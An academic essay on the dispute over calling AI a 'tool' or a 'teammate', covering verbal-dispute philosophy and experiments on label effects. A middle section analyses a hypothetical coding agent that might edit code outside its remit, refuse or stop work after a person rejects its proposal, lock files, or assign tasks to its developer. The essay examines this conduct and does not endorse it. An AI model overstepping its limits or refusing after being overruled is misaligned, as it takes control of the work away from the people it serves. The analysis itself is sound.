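Sarkar's premises support his complaint about "collaborator" better than they support his recommendation of "tool". He says the tool model has two parties, the toolmaker and the user, while AI has a third. Someone who calls the drone planner a tool can forget the people who labelled its aerial photographs just as easily as someone who calls it a teammate, because few people think about who made their tools. His argument better supports his claim that human-AI collaboration is really collaboration between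 humans, "distanced and disguised". That claim describes the labellers' place in the work, which neither "tool" nor "teammate" does.

The labour argument also depends on how engineers train a system. A program that learns a game entirely by playing against itself uses no labellers, so on this argument alone, calling it a "collaborator" would be less objectionable than calling ChatGPT one. Sarkar replies that such methods suit only narrow settings and that some situations will always need human-labelled data. Separately, he argues that an AI collaborator would have to behave like a human one in all important respects, and that current systems don't. McCarthy's critics object to this kind of condition, which working dogs also fail.

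In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object that collaboration assumes parties of similar standing, each capable of intentional action and moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues its ends, but a person chose those ends, and that person may not be the one using it. An AI "co-worker" will usually belong to the employer, so an employee who thinks of it as a colleague may forget whose interests it serves.

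The teammate camp can answer the objection about rank, since the members of an infantry squad differ in authority and still form a team. The objection about ownership is harder to answer, because a sergeant outranks a private but doesn't choose the private's goals in life, and nobody owns either of them. The dog example helps a little, because a police force owns its dogs and decides what they search for. But a police dog doesn't report to headquarters on its handler's performance. A drone planner easily could, and the operator would have good reason to know that before treating the planner as one of the crew.

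### What research on teams can offer

Teammate advocates have their own reason to think the word matters, which is that it affects what researchers notice:

1. Researchers have spent decades learning how teams of people divide roles, coordinate and train.
2. Machines and people who depend on each other face many of the same problems.
3. Researchers who think of the machine as a teammate use that knowledge and ask about those problems. Researchers who think of it as a tool are less likely to.
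4. The word "teammate" therefore leads to better research and, through it, to better systems.

The National Academies committee describes a long history of work on teams in the military, healthcare, manufacturing, emergency response and other fields. In the McCarthy exchange, Mica Endsley gave three reasons why her committee had chosen the team frame: a group of people and machines meets the definition of a team; teams adapt, and their members support each other and back each other up; and the need for machines to coordinate with people increases as the machines become more capable.

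Endsley's last reason may surprise a tool advocate, because a better dishwasher needs less attention than a worse one. If a drone planner only draws routes before launch, the operator can look at the map and approve it. If the planner can also reroute three drones in flight when the wind changes, it has to show the operator what it changed and why, and she has to tell it about a helicopter she can see. Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote the work on coactive design, and Alonso Vera of NASA take the same position in *No AI Is an Island* (2019), where they argue that a more intelligent machine needs more collaborative skill. They describe teaming as a guide to which AI capabilities engineers should build and how, and say they are not calling for a new capability.

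Thinking of a car and its driver as a team focuses attention on the handover between them, which is only a detail in Shneiderman's list of tasks. He divides the work clearly, assigning lane-keeping largely to the car and the response to an emergency vehicle to the driver. But if an ambulance comes up from behind while the car is keeping its lane and the driver is half-attentive, someone who thinks in terms of teams will immediately ask which of them detects it first, how one alerts the other, and how both register that the driver now has control. Shneiderman can answer these questions, and he recommends alerts for distracted drivers.

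Nancy Cooke also uses the teammate frame to judge machines. In ASU News' *AI as teammate* (2024), she says that AI can be a good or bad teammate, and that by "teammate" she means something with its own roles and responsibilities. An AI planner that finds excellent routes but never reports that a forecast is doubtful might still be a bad teammate. Her word "responsibilities" is as ambiguous as Xu and Gao's, since it could mean tasks or accountability for the result.

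### Asking the same questions without the word

McCarthy collects three lists of research questions that came from thinking about machines as teammates. Kapalo, Phillips and Fiore (2016) and Phillips, Schaefer and colleagues (2016) took theirs from human-animal teams, and Cooke and colleagues (2023) from research on team cognition. The two 2016 lists share an author and four questions, so the three lists contain sixteen different questions out of twenty. The table applies six of them to the drone planner.

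| Question | List | For the drone planner | Does it need the word "teammate"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do team members signal intention? | Kapalo and colleagues | How does the operator learn that a drone is about to turn back? | No. Shneiderman's previews address it |
| How does trust develop or diminish over time? | Both 2016 lists | Does the operator check routes less carefully after a month without errors? | No. It applies to any automation |
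| What part does learning together play in trust? | Both 2016 lists | Do the operator and planner do better if they practise as a pair? | Not strictly, but "tool" is unlikely to suggest it |
| Can interdependence vary over time? | Cooke and colleagues | Does the operator rely on the planner more in high wind? | No. Joint-activity researchers study it |
| Must all members understand the hierarchy in the same way? | Cooke and colleagues | If two operators disagree, whose instruction does the planner follow? | No. Any system with several users raises it |
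| Do teammates have to be human? | Cooke and colleagues | Is the planner a member of the crew? | Yes, because the question is about the word |

A researcher could ask nearly all of these questions without calling the planner a teammate, and the joint-activity researchers already do something close to this. Michael Rayo and his colleagues have studied how to organise people and machines around an early-warning alarm in healthcare. They measure how well the whole arrangement performs, how suddenly it breaks down and how far it can stretch when conditions get harder. Rayo said in the McCarthy exchange that his group was also developing 20 detailed rules of thumb for designing joint activity. Such work covers much of what Endsley wants from the team frame, including backup and adaptation.

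Researchers can ask a question without using a particular word, but they might not have thought of the question without it. McCarthy defends the lists as a way to discover such questions. Research on human teams produced the idea of a mental model, which led people to ask whether a machine needs one, and then whether a dog has anything like it. Rayo avoids both labels but still takes his minimum requirements from the "team player" papers. A defender of the teammate view can say that Rayo is using the results of a metaphor he would now like to drop.

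The history only partly supports this defence. In 1985, long before he and his colleagues wrote about team players, Woods described joint cognitive systems and argued that people and machines have partial, overlapping expertise and could together outperform either alone. So the central idea of judging people and machines as one unit didn't come from calling the machine a team player. The more specific questions, such as the one about learning together, came more from the comparison with teams and animals. The word was therefore useful to some researchers at some stages, but Tong claims much more for it than that.

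In the 2023 exchange, McCarthy and Christopher Miller also argue that users will behave as if a machine were a teammate anyway, so researchers should at least be free to think of it as one, and designers should plan for how people will behave. People treat complicated machines socially with very little prompting. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people were polite even to very basic computer interfaces.

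If people respond socially to a machine whatever anyone calls it, a new name on the manual should change little, so this argument undermines the claim that the name matters. Experiments such as *What's in a Name?* (2026) test directly whether the name makes a difference. A tool advocate can also use the same premise to argue the opposite. If people see minds in machines too easily, designers should try to prevent it. McCarthy leaves open whether preventing it would improve performance or simply put people off using the system. Whether people respond socially to machines is also a separate issue from whether machines can be teammates. Nass showed that people are polite to computers, but he and Groom later argued that robots couldn't be teammates.

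Tulk Jesso raised a risk that neither camp usually considers. She worries that people who get used to treating machines as somewhat human may find it easier to treat human colleagues as somewhat less human, and become ruder or less fair to them. She presented this as a possibility for research, and McCarthy said the idea was new to him.

### A matter of degree

Shneiderman and Endsley debated the question in June 2022, in the notes on human-centred AI that Shneiderman emails to subscribers. McCarthy draws on their exchange for the supertool cycle and the typical examples of digital cameras, GPS devices and surgical robots. Critics of the tool view find these examples too simple, because teammate researchers mostly care about difficult mental work that people and machines do in parallel. The complaint is fair for cameras but less fair for Shneiderman's other examples, such as Mars rovers and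 airliners, though the machine's job is largely settled in advance in those too.

In the McCarthy exchange, Endsley said that Shneiderman thinks AI "cannot be a teammate, only a tool". He treats the two as different kinds of thing. Endsley thinks the difference depends more on what the machine does, since she admits that very little AI yet acts like a teammate but evidently thinks more of it could.

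Others treat the choice openly as a matter of degree. Joseph Lyons wrote in the same exchange that many machines are tools but may at times be "teammate-like". He and Kevin Wynne had already built a questionnaire to measure this. People rate a machine on five-point scales for six qualities:

- its capacity to act for itself
- its goodwill
- how far its work and theirs depend on each other
- its attention to the relationship
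- the richness of its communication
- whether it seems to have a mind and to share their picture of the task

The drone planner could score high for interdependence and low for goodwill on such a questionnaire, and nobody would have to decide whether it was "really" a teammate. But the scores measure users' impressions of the planner. An engineer could raise some of them by giving it a friendlier voice without changing its routes, which is what Shneiderman fears designers will do.

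The title of the essay collection in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*, also suggests a matter of degree, but the question in its abstract is whether an AI system should be *viewed* as a tool or a teammate. The essays appeared online in June 2025 and in the journal's June 2026 issue, so the field still puts the question both ways. The two questions are separate, because engineers could make the drone planner more teammate-like by having it report uncertainty about the weather without being prompted and still call it a tool, or they could call it a teammate without changing the code.

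People who reject the word "tool" may not favor "teammate" either. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends the tool view against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said in an interview that AI is an agent and not a tool. Harari was warning that AI could take power away from people. He objects to "tool" because it makes AI sound safer than it is, and "teammate" would do little to fix that.

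Shneiderman accepts that control and automation come in degrees, and he expects both to shift as machines improve. He describes how early automatic transmissions performed poorly and engineers refined them over several decades until they were generally better than drivers at changing gear. Drivers handed over nearly all of that work but kept a way to take control on steep hills and icy roads. By Miller's test of complexity and independence, the transmission should have moved toward being a teammate, but it is still part of the car.

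## What disagreement remains once both words are removed

Shneiderman and Endsley could agree about everything an automatic transmission does and still differ over what to call it. Philosophers have ways to tell whether a dispute like this is only about a word. Their standard example comes from William James, in *What Pragmatism Means* (1907).

James came back from a walk in the mountains to find his camping party arguing about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man runs round the tree to get a look at it, but it moves as fast as he does and keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, and the party was arguing about whether he also goes round the squirrel. James told them that it depended on what they meant. The man does go round the squirrel in the sense that he is first north of it, then east, south and west. But he never gets to its side or behind its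 back, because it keeps its belly towards him the whole time, so in another sense he doesn't go round it. Most of the party thought this settled the matter, but one or two called it an evasion and said they had meant plain English "round".

James took a general test from the story. A dispute is serious only if it makes a practical difference to someone which side is right. If two people write the same specification for the drone planner and disagree only over its title, their dispute seems to fail that test, unless the title itself makes a practical difference.

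### Barring the disputed word

James's solution works when people can say what they mean by the disputed phrase. "Teammate" is harder, because researchers have published several definitions and many people use the word without having one in mind. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a method that doesn't depend on definitions. He calls it the method of elimination:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
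2. In the words that remain, look for a sentence that the two sides still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one and isn't itself verbal.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was about more than the word. If there is none, it was wholly verbal.

People who argue over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But if people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they may have nothing left to disagree about, since they accept the same facts about its size and orbit.

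The method fails when a word is so basic that people can't state their disagreement without it. If a language's only moral word were "good", for example, barring it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. "Tool" and "teammate" aren't basic in that way, because an engineer can describe what a machine does without either word.

Chalmers also points out that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on. Shneiderman and Cooke may disagree only about words when they argue over "A Mars rover is a teammate", since they could accept the same account of how the controllers and the rover divide the work. Shneiderman's disagreement with Klein over the same sentence could be substantive, because Klein and his colleagues expect more of a team player than Cooke's definition of a team requires.

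### What "merely" adds

A dispute can be verbal and still be worth having. Chalmers gives the examples of a court deciding whether an act counts as murder and of political arguments over whether to call something torture. He reserves "merely verbal" for disputes in which nothing important depends on the word. The diagnosis matters because, according to Cohnitz (2020) in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, a dispute that really is merely verbal should be declared over.

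The philosopher Carrie Jenkins gave a stricter account in 2014. On her definition, two people are having a merely verbal dispute if they sincerely appear to disagree, but don't disagree about the subject matter, and only seem to because they use some piece of language differently. Knoll gives the example of the word "billion", which two people can use for different numbers and so argue about a total they both accept.

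In *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, J. T. M. Miller (2022) objects to this definition because Jenkins gives no way to identify the subject matter. In his example, two people in a pub argue over whether Bernie Sanders won "the election" with 79.6% or 69.8% of the vote. One means the Alaskan primary and the other the Hawaiian one, and each would accept both figures if asked. Miller therefore calls a dispute merely verbal when each person already accepts what the other is asserting but hasn't noticed.

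Miller's objection applies to the argument over AI. The two camps agree about most of what the drone planner should do, but they disagree about how engineers should picture a machine while designing it. Someone who calls the dispute merely verbal is treating the first question as its subject matter and needs to say why.

Miller's test also counts against calling the dispute merely verbal. People who had only misunderstood each other should stop arguing once they realize it. Shneiderman debated the question with Endsley in 2022 but, by Xu's account, was still strongly against the word "teammate" a year later. This is weak evidence, since people can be stubborn, and some of James's campers went on arguing even after he had drawn the distinction for them.

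### A repair that crosses a boundary

The method of elimination needs a case in which the camps might want different behaviour from the same machine. The drone planner is unsuitable because its behaviour gives them little to disagree about. An AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks with software tools and little step-by-step instruction, is a better case.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to repair the program that prints invoices, and tells it to stay within the invoicing code. The agent finds that the fault is in separate tax code that the checkout and refund programs also use. It can't repair the invoices properly without changing the tax code, and the developer is writing a discount feature that depends on that code.

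We can ask what the agent may do without using the words "tool", "teammate", "partner", "collaborator" or "supertool". Neither camp was writing about an agent like this, so the answers in the table are inferences from what each has said about other machines, including the demands on both camps' lists.

| May the agent… | Tool camp's texts | Teammate camp's texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| change the tax code unasked? | No. The user previews an action and starts it | Generally no. People have authority, and the operator directs how tasks move | Agreement |
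| refuse an instruction? | Yes, where people have built in a limit | Yes, in a limiting role, and with a signal before it drops out | Agreement on built-in limits; silence on the agent's own judgement |
| propose another goal? | Silent. Users form and revise their intent | Yes. Agents should be able to negotiate goals | Possible disagreement |
| interrupt the developer? | Yes, but without annoying disruptions | Yes, while keeping down the costs of coordination | Agreement |
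| redirect the developer's own work? | Silent on giving people work | The texts point both ways | Possible disagreement |

Both camps would have the agent stop before changing the invoicing code. Both could also let it prepare the tax change without being asked, in a separate copy that the developer can inspect before it affects the shop. Shneiderman would call this a preview.

Each camp allows exceptions, though. Shneiderman makes one for devices such as airbags. The National Academies committee says only that people should have authority "in general". Its glossary includes "on-the-loop" control, in which a system works too fast or on too much material for people to catch errors beforehand, though they may still be able to switch it off. It also includes adaptive automation, which changes its own level of automation in response to things like the time or the person's state. The committee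 defines these arrangements there without recommending them for any particular job.

It isn't obvious which rule applies if the faulty tax code is overcharging a customer every few seconds while the developer is asleep. Someone from either camp could argue that the agent should wait, or that it should switch off the checkout and wake her. The texts don't specify how urgent a problem must be before the exception applies, and the words "tool" and "teammate" don't indicate what threshold each camp would choose.

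**Refusing.** Suppose the developer, in a hurry, tells the agent to edit the tax code anyway, but a company rule blocks unreviewed changes to that code. The agent's refusal is then an interlock of the kind Shneiderman approves of, and the National Academies committee also allows for such a refusal.

The case is harder when there is no such rule and the agent judges the change to be a bad idea. Klein and colleagues want an agent to accept direction, but also to signal before it abandons joint work. These demands require the agent to give notice if it is going to stop, but don't settle whether it may stop. Shneiderman's interlocks don't help either, because in each of his examples people decided on the limit in advance.

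Both camps agree that an agent should interrupt the developer sometimes but not constantly, which isn't precise enough to build from. Asking about every file will annoy the developer, but an agent that never asks may spend hours on the wrong fix. Experiments with developers should determine how often it interrupts, and the best rate probably varies with the job.

That leaves the other two rows, on goals and on redirecting the developer. In both, the teammate camp's answer depends on its particular use of a technical term.

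### Shared words that may hide a difference

Chalmers notes that agreement can be verbal too, since two people may accept the same sentence only because they understand a key word in it differently. His remedy is to apply the method again to the words in the answers. Three terms in the literature on human-autonomy teaming need this treatment.

**Directability.** The National Academies glossary uses Johnson and Bradshaw's 2021 definition of directability: "One's ability to influence the behavior of others and complementarily be influenced by others". This influence goes both ways, whereas the glossary defines meaningful human control only as people's ability to make timely, informed choices that influence AI systems.

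For disputes about definitions, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions. Let directability-1 be the person's ability to change what the agent does, and let directability-2 be the ability of each to change what the other does. Shneiderman certainly wants directability-1. Whether he would reject directability-2 depends on what counts as influence, and the invoice case has at least three candidates:

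- The agent warns the developer that its repair will break her discount feature, and she decides to pause her work.
- The agent locks the tax code during the repair, so she can't save changes to it.
- The agent puts a task on her list and marks it as due by noon.

Shneiderman recommends alerts, so he should not object to the warning. The lock resembles his interlocks, and he could accept it if the developer had agreed to it beforehand and could remove it. The task on her list is different, because the agent is deciding how she spends her morning. That also conflicts with some of the teammate camp's own texts, such as the NASA tenet that puts the operator, not the machine, in charge of moving tasks.

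The two-way definition sounds like a large difference between the camps, but most of that difference disappears once someone specifies what kind of influence they mean. The camps still disagree about whether software may assign work to the person it is working with. Johnson and Bradshaw's definition allows this but does not require it.

Klein and colleagues include goal negotiation among their ten challenges, and Shneiderman has no matching requirement. The committee's glossary, following Chiou and Lee (2021), defines cooperation as negotiating and aligning individual goals when they differ from a joint goal. The committee adds that teammates are willing to give up some individual benefit for the team. But under the glossary's entry on supervisory control, the human operator determines the goals of the overall system.

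The two entries are compatible if a person sets the joint goal and only the smaller goals under it are negotiable. In the invoice case, the joint goal is that customers get correct invoices, and the agent's own goal is to get the program running without leaving the invoicing code. The agent has found that its own goal no longer serves the joint one, so it proposes instead to correct the tax calculation for all three programs, which would take until tomorrow. A tool advocate could accept that behaviour and describe it as displaying options and their consequences.

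But "negotiate" usually means more than "suggest". A buyer and a seller negotiate because either of them can walk away. If Klein and colleagues would let the agent raise its proposal again after the developer rejects it, or stop work until she reconsiders, goal negotiation conflicts with their own demand that agents accept direction. If they would have the agent make its case once and then do as it is told, Shneiderman has little reason to object. The disagreement is about what the agent may do after a person has refused, which the word "negotiate" leaves open.

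Another question is which goals an agent may discuss. Saying that the shop should postpone its discount goes further than saying that the repair needs a day longer than planned. The developer may have no power to decide that, and her manager may not want an agent raising it.

**Independence.** Researchers often define the field of human-autonomy teaming using a 2022 review of its experiments, written by O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues. The review reportedly requires a machine teammate to reach at least level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer still needs a person's approval.

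In his slides *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, Nathan McNeese defines the technology in such teams as autonomous, "independent of human control". He credits the definition to the 2022 review and a 2018 paper. Read literally, it seems to conflict with a threshold at level 5, because a system at that level has to wait for human approval.

The most likely explanation is that "control" has two meanings here. The agent can work independently, finding the fault and writing the repair without step-by-step instructions, but still need the developer's permission to install the repair. McNeese sat on the National Academies committee, which favours human authority, so he presumably doesn't mean that a machine teammate needs no permission. The committee also describes the level of automation as the control or authority "granted to the AI system", which implies that it came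 from someone else. Its glossary allows for partly autonomous systems that need human input for part of a task.

If level 5 is the threshold, it doesn't separate the two camps, because Shneiderman's supertool also waits for the user and can operate at that level. Any distinction has to come from McNeese's other criteria, which require the team's members to work interdependently towards a common goal and the machine to have a unique role and "a significant degree of agency". He reports that 76 studies met these criteria. But "significant" isn't quantified, so two researchers could classify the same machine differently even if they agree about everything it does.

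Other researchers put the boundary elsewhere. In the experiment reported in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant monitored four software agents under four levels of autonomy. At level 1, the lowest, the agents detected objects but did not help identify them, yet the paper's description of the task still calls them teammates. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* is much more demanding and reserves "teaming" for collaboration that is as interdependent as possible and includes social bonding. An agent at level 5 could therefore meet the first usage but not the second.

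### Whether the leftover questions belong to the original dispute

Once "tool" and "teammate" are removed, the camps may still disagree about whether an agent can press for a different goal and whether it can assign work to a person. Under Chalmers's method, this leftover disagreement shows that the original dispute was about substance only if it was part of that dispute. As a rough test, he says that if the two sides came to agree on the leftover question, either way, they should then agree on the original question too.

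Agreement on whether agents should propose goals would not resolve the dispute over "teammate". If Shneiderman became convinced that they should, he would still object to the word, because his objections are about imitation and responsibility. If Cooke became convinced that they never should, the invoice agent would still meet her definition of a team, which doesn't require members to propose goals.

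For most people in the dispute, the question about goals is real but separate from the question of what to call AI. They could settle it without mentioning teammates, and would probably find that easier. Klein and colleagues are a partial exception, because they list goal negotiation among the things an agent needs to be a team player. If they dropped that requirement, they would have to change what they mean by "team player".

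Shneiderman's actual objections fit the original dispute much better, but they are objections to a word, or to the picture that comes with it, so they are hard to state once the word is barred. Chalmers doesn't count a disagreement as left over if it bears on the original dispute only by settling how to use a word. For example, astronomers might disagree about whether to use their terms in whatever way is most useful to science. An answer could settle whether Pluto is a planet, but only by settling how to use the word "planet". By the same rule, the central part of Shneiderman's case is verbal, though not merely verbal, because he thinks people will design worse machines if they choose the wrong word.

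### Arguing about which word to use

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how an argument about a word can be a genuine disagreement. In their example, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes but disagree about whether to count it as spicy, which matters because in most kitchens people stop adding spice once everyone accepts that description. In a metalinguistic negotiation like this one, each speaker recommends a way of using a word by using it that way.

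Another of their examples is closer to the dispute over AI. Callers to a sports radio programme argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Everyone knew how fast he was and which races he had won. They disagreed about whether "athlete" should cover a horse, perhaps because they had different views about which creatures deserve which kinds of recognition. People who ask whether a search dog or a software agent is a teammate may also know all the relevant facts and be arguing over what standing to give it.

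Plunkett and Sundell separate the topic of such an argument from the motive for it. If a couple choosing a car argue about whether Subarus are good cars, that question is their topic, and their only motive is the need to buy a car. Similarly, Shneiderman can be arguing about the word "teammate" because he cares about responsibility. A reply that addresses only the word, such as that dogs are teammates too, may not address that concern.

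Part of the AI dispute is openly about which words designers should use. Shneiderman recommends "supertool" and "tele-bot" and gives his reasons. His statement that computers are not teammates is closer to the chili case, because it sounds like a fact about computers, and a reader may look for the missing ability that would make a computer a teammate. Endsley seems to read him this way when she says he thinks that AI *cannot* be a teammate. But if he is recommending a use of the word, no new ability would change his mind, and evidence about what the latest agents can do is irrelevant.

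McNeese argues the opposite just as flatly, writing that teaming is "not just a metaphor" because AI systems already work in places where people expect team behaviour from them. He concludes that some systems, though not all, need a broad understanding of that behaviour now. This is a good argument for building such behaviour into the invoice agent, but it doesn't support calling the agent a teammate, because it would be just as good if everybody called the agent a tool.

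The argument over whether the chili is "spicy" is worth having only because the word affects what cooks do. Plunkett and Sundell are clear that this is a fact about kitchens, not part of the word's meaning. They also concede that it may not matter much whether people count Missouri as part of the Midwest, though it can matter a great deal whether a government calls its drug policy a "war". The comparison with chili therefore doesn't establish that the argument over "teammate" is important. If engineers and operators behave the same way whether they hear "tool" or "teammate", that argument could matter as little as the one over Missouri.

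### What kind of disagreement each one is

People can settle the remaining verbal questions by saying what they mean, and the empirical ones by collecting evidence. Evidence can also help answer the normative questions, which are about what people ought to allow, but it can't settle them on its own.

| Question | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Are a Mars rover and its controllers a team? | Verbal | Saying which definition of "team" is in use |
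| Is a system that waits for approval "independent of human control"? | Verbal | Saying whether "control" means control over the method or the final say |
| Does an agent that questions its goal prevent more mistakes than its interruptions cost? | Empirical | Testing the same agent with and without that behaviour |
| Does the word "teammate" lead designers to copy people? | Empirical | Giving designers the same brief in different words |
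| How long must a person have to object before silence counts as consent? | Empirical and normative | Measuring how long people need to understand a change, then deciding how many missed errors are acceptable |
| May an agent stop work after a person has rejected its proposal? | Normative | Deciding what authority requires |
| May an agent assign work to a person? | Normative | Deciding who may direct an employee's time |
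| Should people call AI agents teammates? | Normative, but dependent on evidence | Finding out what the word does, then judging whether that is good |

Some of the empirical questions are harder than they look. McNeese reports that teams of people and machines generally perform worse than all-human teams, although some mixed teams have done better. He attributes the gap mainly to designers not giving the machines team behaviours. A tool advocate could conclude from the same results that designers should stop putting machines in a team member's role. The gap alone fits either explanation, so researchers would have to add the missing behaviours to a machine, see whether the gap closes, and then compare that machine with a well-designed supertool doing the same job.

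Tool and teammate advocates don't divide neatly on the normative questions in the table. A tool advocate might be happy for an agent to stop work after a rejected proposal if the company had written that rule in advance. A teammate advocate who takes human authority seriously might want the agent to carry on as instructed. An employer's view on whether software can give its staff tasks would probably depend more on labour law and cost than on any metaphor.

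Both camps began with the last question in the table, but its answer depends on the answers to the other questions more than theirs depend on it. If calling an agent a tool rather than a teammate doesn't change how it is designed, how its users treat it or how its failures are investigated, neither camp gains much by choosing the name.

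## Whether the label alone changes how people treat the same system

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns operators to use the drone planner with either the tool manual or the teammate manual. If the two groups then rate or use the planner differently, only the wording can have caused the difference, which is called a label effect. Other comparisons in the dispute are harder to interpret because the things compared differ in more than their labels. People treat a search dog differently from a map, but the dog also behaves differently, and a product designed by teammate advocates might differ from a supertool in a dozen features.

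Label effects are also the most direct test of the view that the dispute is only about words. If a new name for the same code changed how people supervised it, that would count heavily against this view, more than a change only in their questionnaire answers would.

### The blue team and the blue computer

Psychologists had reason to expect a strong effect, because very small cues can make people feel like a team. In a 1990 experiment, David Wilder gave people badges with a team name and put them in a room labelled with the same name. They were then more influenced by messages that seemed to come from their own team, although everyone read the same messages. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon tried something similar with a computer.

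In the experiment, 56 undergraduates ranked twelve items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, discussed each item with a computer, and then ranked them again. The experimenters told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Within each half, they told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and others that they would be evaluated on their own work alone. The computer gave everyone the same comments. A formula generated the computer's ranking from each student's first ranking, so that it disagreed equally with everyone.

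The team name had no detectable effect. Students on the blue team did not feel more like the computer's partners, think more highly of its information or move their rankings closer to its ranking. The shared evaluation affected all seven outcomes that Nass and colleagues measured. For the change in rankings, the F statistic, which averages about 1 when a treatment does nothing, was 0.23 for the team name and 10.80 for the shared evaluation.

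The shared evaluation was also just something the experimenters told students, so words did change how people treated an identical machine. But those words gave the students a stake in the computer's performance, while the label "blue team" contained no information about how the work would go. Writing "your supervisor will assess you and the planner together" in a manual does more to change how people treat the planner than writing "teammate". The change may not be for the better, since students who expected a shared evaluation moved towards the computer's ranking even though a formula had produced it from their own, without any knowledge of deserts.

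Nass and colleagues argued that the small sample couldn't explain why the team name had no detectable effect, because the F values for the name were all below 1. But with 28 students on each side of the comparison, their data are still compatible with a real effect of about half a standard deviation, and later researchers have found label effects smaller than that.

### Framing compared with team building

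In 2019, James Walliser and colleagues, including Tyler Shaw of George Mason University, published two experiments in *Team Structure and Team Building Improve Human-Machine Teaming with Autonomous Agents*. Shaw describes the designs and results in a report to the US Air Force, *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022). Each experiment had 60 participants, who played a game developed to train US Navy personnel to defend ships against missiles. Half believed their partner was a person at the next computer, and the other half believed it was an autonomous agent.

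In the first experiment, the researchers told some players that the partner was a teammate and that they should aim for the best team performance. They told the others to consider the partner a tool that they could direct or bypass. Players with a "teammate" gave higher ratings on six of ten measures of attitude, including trust, cohesion and confidence. They did not score higher in the game or on the measure called "team perception". The second result is odd, because they had just been told they were on a team, but it matches the result from 1996.

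In the second experiment, the researchers had some pairs play a cooperative version of Tetris before the game and others complete an online exercise in which they set goals and clarified their roles. The exercise raised nine of the ten attitude measures, and this time it also raised the players' scores in all three scoring categories.

Shaw concludes that a label alone may not be enough to get the benefits of teamwork. The result could also fit the view that AI is a tool, since anyone about to operate a complicated machine may do better after working out what they want to achieve and which jobs the machine will handle. Shneiderman could include the same exercise in a training course for a supertool without using the word "team".

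In *The Perception of Teamwork With an Autonomous Agent Enhances Affect and Performance*, Mead, Walliser and Shaw (2017) had already found that performance improved when they made the partners' tasks depend on each other. In this group's experiments, changing the work or the preparation for it raised scores, but changing the framing did not.

The framing in the 2019 experiment included more than a label, however, because permission to bypass a partner is an instruction about how to play. In his dissertation on the same two experiments, *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* (2017), Walliser reports that the teammate frame improved behaviour as well as attitudes. The label may have caused these improvements, or the players may simply have followed their instructions. The null result for scores is also inconclusive, because with 30 players under each frame, the experiment was likely to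 detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

### Working live with a language model

*Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 778 people worked online in real time with a commercially available language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The person and the model depended on each other. The researchers presented the same model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate.

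People trusted the model more and wrote to it in a more positive tone when the researchers had called it a teammate. Their earlier experience with AI still predicted how they saw the model.

The tone of people's messages is behavior, so it is better evidence than a questionnaire alone. But the effects of a friendlier tone are hard to know. An operator who writes warmly to the drone planner might tell it more about the weather, or might be less inclined to question its route. Flathmann and colleagues also report that perceptions of performance were generally high for the "teammate" model, but such perceptions could rise without any improvement in the work.

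Flathmann and other colleagues had found less favourable reactions in 2023, when they asked people about AI teammates they had not yet worked with. Calling the AI a tool instead of a teammate made people feel slightly more secure in their jobs and slightly more willing to adopt it. People accepted an AI that did an equal share of a task, but they generally felt less secure in their jobs as its share grew.

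The two results are compatible. Someone can trust a particular model while working with it and still dislike hearing that an employer plans to add AI "teammates" to the staff. In *Teammate or tool?*, an interview by Rebecca Hoffa for Purdue University, the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson says the everyday people she talks to usually react badly to the idea. They worry about their jobs and about what it implies about their own worth if software can have the same standing.

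### Does the word make people see a mind?

In *What's in a Name?*, published in *Human Factors* in June 2026, Harris-Watson, Changyoon Byun and Lindsay Larson proposed and tested the explanation that the label "teammate" affects people through mind perception, the attribution of mental states to something. These include agency, which covers planning, reasoning and pursuing goals, and conscious experience, which covers emotions and sensations. People can find a grammar checker very reliable without supposing that it wants anything, so mind perception is different from a judgement of quality.

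In an initial survey, 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week each thought of one AI system and rated how far it was a tool, a support and a teammate. Those who saw the system more as a teammate attributed more agency and conscious experience to it than those who saw it more as a tool. Because the employees chose these roles themselves, the survey can't show whether thinking of the system as a teammate led them to see a mind in it, or seeing a mind in it led them to think of it as a teammate.

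In the second study, an experiment, 485 students read about a newcomer joining their team at work. The newcomer was either a person or an AI, and the text called it either a "teammate" or a "support". On a seven-point scale, students rated the AI's agency 4.68 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). Ratings of its conscious experience hardly differed, at 2.73 and 2.56. For human newcomers, the label made no difference to either rating, presumably because people already assume that a new colleague has a mind. Humans averaged 5.87 for agency and 5.91 for conscious experience.

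The agency gap is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the blue-team label had an effect of that size in 1996, an experiment with 56 people would probably have missed it.

"Support" may be too close in meaning to "teammate", so the third study compared "teammate" with "tool". A new group of 505 students read about an AI joining their team. This time, students clearly attributed more agency and conscious experience to the AI when it was called a "teammate".

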